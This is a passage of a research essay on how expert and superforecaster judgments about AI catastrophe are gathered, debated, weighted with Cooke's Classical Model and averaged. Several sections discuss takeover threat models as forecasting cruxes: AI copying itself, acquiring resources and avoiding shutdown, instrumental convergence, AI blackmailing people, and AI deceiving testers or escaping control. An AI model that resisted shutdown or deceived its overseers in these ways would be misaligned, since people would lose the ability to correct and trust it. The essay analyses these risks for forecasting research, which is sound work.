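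The best-supported result for the four questions is that they reduce overconfidence compared with asking for a range with a fixed level of confidence. Hemming and colleagues also used the protocol to collect forecasts on 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They report that a plain average of a diverse group's answers is often at least as accurate as the group's middle-ranked member, and that the averaged ranges are often better calibrated. Groups of 5 to 12 people get most of this benefit. But averaging independent answers can produce such an advantage without discussion, so the comparison doesn't show that exchanging reasons helped. Weighting members by their scores on test questions improved some of the Great Barrier Reef results, but might not do so elsewhere.

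The fourth question is a useful check on the range, but organisers shouldn't use people's confidence to decide whom to believe. Dalkey's students who rated their own competence or confidence highly were no more accurate as a group than the full panel. The panel's average rating was more informative, because panels with a higher average rating on a question tended to give answers closer to the truth.

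### When the judges are not the experts

In nearly all of this research, people share their reasons with peers and then give their own estimates. It suggests that a structured exchange is usually better than a meeting, and gives some reason to think that specific facts help more than opinions. Delphi experiments don't test whether a generalist forecaster would make better use of an expert's facts than the expert would.

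The research also gives some reason to expect judges to behave differently from panel members. People in these experiments had usually committed to an answer before they read anyone's reasons, and many studies have found that people give their own opinions more weight than advice. A judge who reads the evidence before giving a number has no earlier answer to defend. This is a reason not to ask every judge for an estimate at the start. Organisers need some early estimates to measure what the evidence changed, but they could ask a random half of the judges for them.

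But a panel of only generalists may lose part of what makes Delphi work. Dalkey's panels improved partly because the members who held firm tended to know better. If none of the judges knows much about AI beyond what is in the dossier, a judge who refuses to move may just be stubborn. So there is less reason to run several rounds among the judges and more reason to let them question the experts.

Bolger and colleagues had one group write reasons and another group read them. Organisers could use this design to score AI experts' explanations by how much they improve forecasters' accuracy, as in the tournament that Karger and colleagues proposed.

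## What experts' arguments did to superforecasters' estimates of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had superforecasters listen to AI experts at length and then estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimates barely changed either time. These are the closest existing tests of separating evidence gathering from probability judgment, although the experts also gave probabilities and the superforecasters did some research of their own.

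### The XPT's long-run estimates

In the later stages of the XPT, experts and superforecasters debated the questions together and then forecast again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives favoured both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, so a participant could do well by learning what other forecasters believed without agreeing with them.

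The table gives the median estimates. The AI figures compare superforecasters with AI experts, and the other figures compare superforecasters with experts in all the tournament's fields. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
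| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The figures for all causes come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear and biological extinction risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

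The experts and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much. One possible reason is that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to argue with by the end. Critics suggested other reasons. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

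### Eight weeks of argument between chosen opponents

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a second study partly to answer these critics. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree learn to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants.

Eleven participants were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and several also had strong forecasting records. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

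The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century could be the most important in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. The two groups then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

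Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Estimate | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
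| Average | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose by 0.02 points while their average fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

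Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of this. Three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a change prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so it can't precisely separate the effect of the news from that of the debate.

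The sceptics' result matters most for a divided procedure because they were in the position of judges. It was an unusually hard test of persuasion because the organisers recruited people who had already heard the XPT's arguments and still put the risk below 1%, which excluded any superforecaster those arguments had pushed above 1%. The final median of 0.12% is therefore not a good guide to what superforecasters in general would say, and judges who had never committed to a number might be easier to persuade.

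### How much of the gap the cruxes explained

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened.

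The question with the most promise for reducing disagreement concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the effect on every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the middle-ranked pair, the answers were:

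| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is now 22.7 points. It would widen to 30.3 if the finding happened and narrow to 19.2 if it didn't. Using 22% as a compromise between their two probabilities for the finding, the average gap afterwards would be:

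0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is a reduction of about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%.

Even this small convergence depends on whose probabilities are right. By the concerned participant's own figures, their estimate will average 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9% once the answer is known, the same as today. The gap shrinks on average only if the finding is less likely than the concerned participant thinks. If its probability is 15%, as the sceptic thinks, the gap shrinks to an average of about 20.9 points.

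How far the finding would narrow the disagreement also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Across the whole group, the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, but would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The difference would shrink by less than one percentage point, but the ratio between the two estimates would fall from 250 to 25. A judge who thinks in factors of ten would call that a large step towards agreement.

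A low starting estimate also limits how much of the gap any single crux can explain, since someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%. Several events together might explain much more, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

The groups' other answers showed that each had little trust in the experts the other relied on. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. Learning whether this had happened would widen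 the gap between the groups' estimates by about 10% on average.

Both groups also gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, someone would find a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it believed should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%. An organiser who built a dossier around the experts' favourite cruxes would therefore be collecting evidence that the sceptics had already said would not change their estimates.

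People may be poor at predicting how they would update. The median concerned participant said they would raise their risk estimate to 37% in the ten-minute version of a question about AI killing increasing numbers of people in two incidents, but lower it to 17% in the hour-long version. Concerned participants also mostly said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had started paying attention.

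### Whether the groups had really engaged

Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether the two groups misunderstood each other by asking participants to give the best arguments on both sides. The groups' summaries mostly matched. Concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and that theories about AI lacked real examples. Sceptics correctly reported that the concerned participants thought alignment was technically difficult and that competition could make companies careless.

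The Forecasting Research Institute's report calls this moderate evidence that poor engagement doesn't explain the disagreement in its executive summary, but strong evidence in its conclusion. Moderate seems right, because a reader of the summary noticed that the sceptics' account left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also felt that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

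Still, the sceptics spent ten working days on the subject, more than most organisers could ask of a judge. If poor engagement were the main problem, that much reading and discussion would probably have had some visible effect.

Modest changes of mind are also common when scientists collaborate with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those projects produced new experimental results, whereas participants in the AI study had little more than arguments and the news to draw on, so their lack of convergence is less surprising.

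### Selection on both sides

The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap in the adversarial collaboration is not evidence of how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are. The gap in the XPT is better evidence, but selection may have contributed to it too.

Matt Clancy argues in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that the experts are more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters are to be too optimistic. People who worry too much about catastrophes may well become experts by choosing to study them, but Clancy sees no reason why people who worry too little would be drawn to forecasting tournaments and do well in them. Experts' work may also never correct their original pessimism. In the XPT, participants who worried more about one risk tended to worry more about others, even when the risks seemed unrelated,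 which fits the idea that some participants were gloomier in general.

Experts may also know of dangers that superforecasters haven't considered. Clancy replies that this advantage should have shrunk because the groups exchanged arguments before giving their final estimates, but this assumes that the exchange conveyed what the experts knew.

Superforecasters may also have a habit that makes them too optimistic. In most tournament questions about dramatic events, nothing dramatic happens before the deadline. People who habitually bet against upheaval do well on such questions, and may carry the habit into a field where it fits less well. But not all forecasters with good records give low estimates. Thirteen members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first, though people could survive a takeover.

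### Rare events and long arguments

One concerned participant explained the disagreement as a difference in which outcome each side treats as the default. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. A concerned person lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and multiplies those. Suppose the sceptic's list has four steps, each with a 20% chance, and the concerned person's has three, each with a 90% chance:

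sceptic's risk = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%

concerned person's risk = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 27%

These invented figures are close to the two groups' actual medians. Each step looks reasonable on its own, and neither person is necessarily making an obvious mistake. But the lists describe the same event, so they can't both be right. Organisers could ask every judge to make both lists and reconcile them before giving a number, because a judge who would accept either list, depending on which came first, doesn't yet have a settled estimate.

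The groups also drew on different precedents. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, that new technologies spread slowly, and that little harm followed earlier alarms, such as the one about computers failing in the year 2000. Concerned participants pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

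Many sceptics also distrusted the form of the concerned group's argument. They saw it as a long chain of theoretical steps, expressed in vague terms such as "intelligence", and thought that reality usually departs from such theories. This would explain why a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, while a theoretical solution to alignment would not change it.

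Readers of the institute's summary argued about who was being reasonable. One suggested that concerned people use long arguments because they have to explain why they expect a break with history, while sceptics can simply say that nothing like this has ever happened. Another agreed but objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. This reader thought an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records is probably weak. A third wondered whether concerned people trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look like special pleading, but nobody has tested whether they do.

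AI progress since 2022 gives the concerned side some support. The median superforecaster in the XPT expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Assuming that things change slowly made both groups' forecasts less accurate, especially the superforecasters'. However, a sceptic can accept that AI abilities are improving quickly and still doubt most of the later steps to extinction.

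The dispute doesn't seem to be mainly about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what prominent optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast, concludes that they disagree about causes and predictions, and about what intelligence and control are. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration regarded even a 1% risk as alarming. One thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%. If so, the choice of some policies doesn't depend on which group is right.

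### What happens after 2030

If the groups disagreed mostly about the next few years, questions resolving by 2030 would have explained more of the gap. Their longer-range forecasts help to show where they part:

| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Concerned figure divided by sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 1.0 |
| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
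| AI does severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

"Powerful AI" means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. "Severe harm" includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below four out of ten.

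The groups agree about whether powerful AI will arrive and disagree more as the outcome gets worse. Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise that views were closer over a thousand years and for a broader set of harms. Broadening the harms reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates the most, from 167 to 4.6, but widens the gap from about 20 percentage points to 27. The longer period then narrows the gap to 10 points. Concerned participants put most of the danger before 2100. The sceptics' medians were 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the thousand years. Participants in both groups stressed how speculative such distant forecasts are.

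The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people long after AI could do 95% of cognitive work, as has happened with driving. They also thought that AI would need advanced robots to gain power over physical resources, and that robots would lag behind. Sceptics gave a 20.4% chance, and the concerned group 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, for reasons such as cost or collective decisions.

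Concerned participants replied that AI could act in the physical world without robots by paying, persuading or blackmailing people. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so powerful AI might soon become overwhelming.

The other main disagreement was over what goals such systems would have. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. The medians for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

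Concerned participants relied on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. People might then be an obstacle, or die as a side effect of how an AI used the Earth's resources. Sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no evidence that it was likely. They argued that only a small share of possible goals would involve killing everyone, that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values.

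A theory about the goals of future systems is hard to turn into evidence for an outside judge. But researchers can test whether today's systems seek resources or resist shutdown, and most sceptics said they would respond to such results. Experts' evidence seems most likely to move superforecasters on this part of the disagreement.

### When both groups judged the same findings

Experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely in METR's pilot, where their median estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration differed by only 2.5 percentage points. Two groups with different backgrounds drew almost the same conclusion from the same hypothetical test result, which is what one would hope for when separating evidence gathering from probability judgment.

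With only eight experts and ten superforecasters, one or two people could have shifted a median noticeably. The outcome they estimated was also faster research, with no harm to anyone. Participants in the adversarial collaboration also assumed a specific test result, that METR had found AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They then estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, and the two groups' medians were 25% and 1%. Shared evidence seems to bring the groups' estimates together when it is only a short step from the outcome.

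Organisers could therefore ask separately about each step between a test result and a catastrophe. The institute's study of AI-enabled biological risk comes closer to this. Its forecasts are for 2028, so both groups can learn something from the outcome within a few years, though a single year without an epidemic would be weak evidence about a small risk.

### Estimates from 2026

LEAP asked its panel about AI catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, using the same threshold as the XPT. The experts gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

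| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' risk estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100 if progress is rapid, and about twelve times as high for 2030. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. Much of the disagreement about AI risk could therefore come from different expectations about the speed of progress, even among people who agree about what each speed would mean.

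LEAP's experts seem less worried than the XPT's were. The median AI expert in the XPT gave 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 without assuming fast progress, which is higher than the figure LEAP's experts gave for the rapid scenario. For the slow scenario, LEAP's experts gave a figure close to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. LEAP recruited a different and broader set of people, so the gap between the two expert groups doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried since 2022.

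The institute's published highlights give superforecasters' medians for a smaller event but not for the catastrophe, so they don't show whether the XPT's gap has closed. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of the smaller event, which is at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. Superforecasters therefore seem willing to predict serious harm from AI. But participants in the adversarial collaboration also agreed closely about powerful AI, while their probabilities of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 167, so agreement on the smaller event is weak evidence about the larger one.

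LEAP's superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than its experts do. If slow timelines were the main reason for superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe in the XPT, those estimates should have risen. If they have stayed low, the more likely explanation is that superforecasters still doubt that advanced AI would want to kill people on that scale, or would be able to. LEAP also asked its superforecasters the catastrophe question, and their medians for each scenario would help distinguish these explanations.

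## Weighting and combining the judges' probabilities

Judges who read the same evidence will give different probabilities, and organisers usually need a single figure. Organisers can weight the judges equally or give more weight to those who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. They also have to choose an averaging rule. When estimates differ by a factor of 100, that choice can change the result more than new evidence would.

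The best-developed weighting method is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Analysts have since used it in more than 100 expert panels, on subjects including volcanoes, food poisoning and melting ice sheets.

### How the Classical Model scores people

Each expert answers some *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the expert doesn't. The expert also answers the target questions, which are the ones the organisers actually care about. For every quantity, the expert gives three numbers:

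- the 5% quantile, a value so low that the truth has only a 5% chance of being below it
- the 50% quantile, or median, which the truth is equally likely to be above or below
- the 95% quantile, a value so high that the truth has only a 5% chance of being above it

These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many seed questions should fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, deviate from them at least as much as this expert did. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the calculation. The first step measures the distance between the actual proportions, s₁ to s₄, and the ideal ones:

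D = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ 0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ 0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ 0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ 0.05)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The second step multiplies D by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert and a large N, the result follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the fourth proportion is fixed once the others are known). The score is the share of that curve at or above the expert's result:

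calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × D)

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. Then D is about 0.044, 2N × D is 0.89, and the score is 0.83. This is the best possible score with ten questions, because the counts must be whole numbers. If the counts are 4, 1, 2 and 3, D is about 1.06, 2N × D is 21.1, and the score is 0.0001.

| True values in each interval | True values within the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
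|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.001 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 10 | 0.0001 |

The second row shows how little we can learn from ten questions. This expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time, which is serious overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly about one time in ten. With the same proportions over 20 questions, the score would drop to 0.006. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten seed questions are enough to identify only gross differences between people, and calls ten a compromise that keeps the work manageable.

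Small differences in the score are even less informative. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical ranges for ten questions. The one whose medians are exactly right on four questions scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as belonging to the interval below it.

Cooke uses this score instead of the Brier score because adding up scores for separate questions can hide poor calibration. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether heads comes up 50 times or 100 times. The calibration score separates the two cases. The Brier score's weakness is less of a problem when several people forecast the same tosses, since anyone who noticed that the coin was biased would get a better Brier score.

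An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the Classical Model also has an *information score*, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers everybody's answers, with a margin of 10% at each end, and works out what share of it each of the expert's four intervals takes up (r₁ to r₄):

information = 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₄)

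For a percentage between 0 and 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score.

An expert's weight is proportional to the two scores multiplied together, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or zero below the cut-off

Information scores in a panel usually differ by a factor of about three at most, whereas calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands or millions, so calibration largely determines the weights. Even if the expert with a calibration score of 0.83 gave wider ranges than the expert who scored 0.0001, the first would get about 4,000 times as much weight.

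The analyst sets the cut-off by scoring the weighted combination on the seed questions, as if it were another expert, and keeping the cut-off that gives the highest score. This often excludes most of the panel. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of how invasive species had affected the Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats would land. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to less than one in 100 million. Two experts received all the weight, one 65% and the other 35%. On the seed questions, the weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight combination of all nine. The equal-weight combination gave similar medians for the target questions, but its 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

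### Whether the weights improve accuracy

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts (27%) had calibration scores above 0.05, whereas about 95% would have if they had all been perfectly calibrated. About a third scored below 0.0001. The experts were established specialists answering questions about their own fields, so these results are strong evidence that experts often judge probability poorly.

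Combining the experts' judgments helped a great deal, even with equal weights, because errors in different directions partly cancelled out. Performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) than equal weights in 31 of the 33 studies. But this comparison used the same seed questions to choose the weights and to test them, so it may overstate the advantage of performance weights.

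Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the combination on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, applied the same test to more studies. The Classical Model's score dropped considerably, and it no longer clearly beat equal weights. They questioned whether writing seed questions was worth the effort, although both ways of combining a panel did significantly better than relying on its best expert.

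In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin then comes up heads and tails equally often. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for heads becomes 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail that was removed. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the combined forecast does badly every time.

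The bias is real, but the exact tie makes this an extreme example. If ten tosses had produced seven heads and three tails, the first expert would keep at least 98% of the weight whichever toss the analyst removed. Colson and Cooke also found large unexplained differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software, which makes the negative result harder to rely on.

In their own test, they train the weights on 80% of the seed questions and test them on the rest. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for training, and they average the results over all of them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies,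 and performance weights did better in 42.

The performance-weighted combinations beat equal weighting because their ranges were much narrower. On questions not used to set the weights, they were slightly less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Giving up a little calibration for narrower ranges makes sense when an engineer needs a usable estimate of how quickly a pipe corrodes, but it is less attractive for AI risk if the main worry is that everyone may be too confident.

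Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the combined estimates came to the true values. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as weighting the experts' full distributions equally. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions. Performance weighting reduced the error by only about another 12%, even though it had the advantage of being tested on the same seed questions that set the weights.

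Cooke has co-written much of the research that supports his method, though the data are public. Hemming and colleagues found that the method improved only some of their Great Barrier Reef results. They think its main merit is that it makes organisers check which way of combining judgments works best, even if that turns out to be equal weighting.

### An alternative to outside judges

The Classical Model is an alternative to the divided procedure because researchers use it to look for good judges of probability among the experts themselves. If they find them, nobody has to hand over evidence, and the experts can draw on everything they know, including what they can't put into words.

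The 33 studies suggest that this would often work. About two-thirds of the panels had at least two experts with calibration scores above 0.05. But about a fifth had none, so no set of weights could have favoured a well-calibrated expert. The organiser of such a panel might have good reason to bring in generalists.

Reputation can't replace the test as a basis for weighting judges. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which the experts rated each other. The ratings matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance on the test questions. In another study, weighting experts by how often other scientists cited them gave poorly calibrated results. A panel of the most eminent AI researchers would therefore not necessarily contain the best judges of AI risk.

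Superforecasters are selected in a similar way. Colson and Cooke point out that the Good Judgment Project in effect gave zero weight to 98% of its participants by choosing them. The two methods differ mainly in whom they test and on what subject. Organisers could therefore give AI experts and superforecasters the same dossier and the same seed questions, then weight each person's probabilities by their score on those questions. This would test the premise that generalists are better at judging probability, instead of assuming it when choosing the judges.

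### Seed questions for AI catastrophe

Seed questions have to be relevant to the target. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the target subject and by whether the answer exists yet. They prefer questions about the future of the same subject, and treat questions about the past of a neighbouring subject as a last resort. For AI risk, the four types might look like this:

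| | Nobody knows the answer yet | The answer exists, but the experts haven't seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Number of times AI agents will break into outside computer systems next year | Share of a company's internal tests in which an unreleased model hid a mistake |
| Neighbouring subject | Best score on a new programming benchmark next year | Number of near misses in an airline's confidential safety records |

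Even the questions in the top row cover only the early steps towards a catastrophe. Organisers can ask how often AI systems deceive their testers, but they have no past cases on which to base a question about how often such deception leads to millions of deaths.

The questions in a set must also be independent, which is difficult to arrange for AI. Ten questions about benchmark scores would all depend on how fast models improve. In the third row of the earlier table of calibration scores, the expert's ranges contained all ten true values, but the score was only 0.001 because every value was above the median. That result would be strong evidence that the expert guesses too low if the questions were independent, but closer to a single wrong guess if one unexpected advance had raised all ten values. Organisers could reduce this problem by mixing questions about capabilities, accidents, laws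 and company spending.

The Classical Model was designed for quantities, but "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" is a yes-or-no question. Hanea and Nane note that a version for such questions exists, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it. They also see no reason to expect that someone who does well at one type of task will do well at another. In two studies, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly those quantities were related. A risk model with several dependent steps requires both skills.

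Very small probabilities make the mismatch worse. Seed questions test whether about one true value in 20 falls below an expert's 5% quantile. They give almost no evidence of whether the expert can tell a risk of 0.4% from one of 3%, which is roughly the disagreement between superforecasters and experts in the XPT. The information score doesn't help either, because Cooke deliberately chose a measure insensitive to the extremes of a distribution, where little constrains experts' judgments.

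There is some evidence that the skill is at least stable within a panel, with some experts doing better than others across a whole set of questions. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members to see how much scores would differ by luck alone. Scores differed far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, with odds of at least a million to one against chance.

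It is mostly unknown whether they are also better on the target questions, even in ordinary uses of the method. Analysts later learned the answers to the target questions in only two of the 45 studies completed by 2006, and in none of the 33 later studies. Dividing the seed questions into training and test sets shows that skill carries over from some seed questions to others, but those questions are usually very similar. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute could weight the XPT's forecasters by their accuracy on its 38 resolved questions. But that accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction, so the weights would probably change the final estimate very little.

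Colson and Cooke give a test of whether expert judgment is suitable. The ideal target is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in principle and for which they have related measurements, perhaps from animals. The behaviour of a god is at the other extreme, because there is no relevant science. Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. The chance that a safety test misses a flaw is fairly close to the toxicity example, but how governments would respond to an AI system that had escaped control is much further from it.

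The Classical Model therefore seems most useful for estimating quantities in a risk model that are similar to ones that can be measured, such as the number of attempted attacks or the time it takes to detect one. Organisers could use different seed questions, and even different panels, for cybersecurity, biology and politics. Using the resulting weights to combine judges' estimates of a single overall probability of extinction would be hard to justify.

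### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

Without good seed questions, organisers may have to count all the judges equally, but they still need a rule for combining the numbers. Suppose they want to combine the final medians of the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which were 20% and 0.12%:

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% |
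| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 1.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.24% |

The *geometric mean of the odds* converts each probability to odds, multiplies them, takes the square root (for two people), and converts the result back:

odds = √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%

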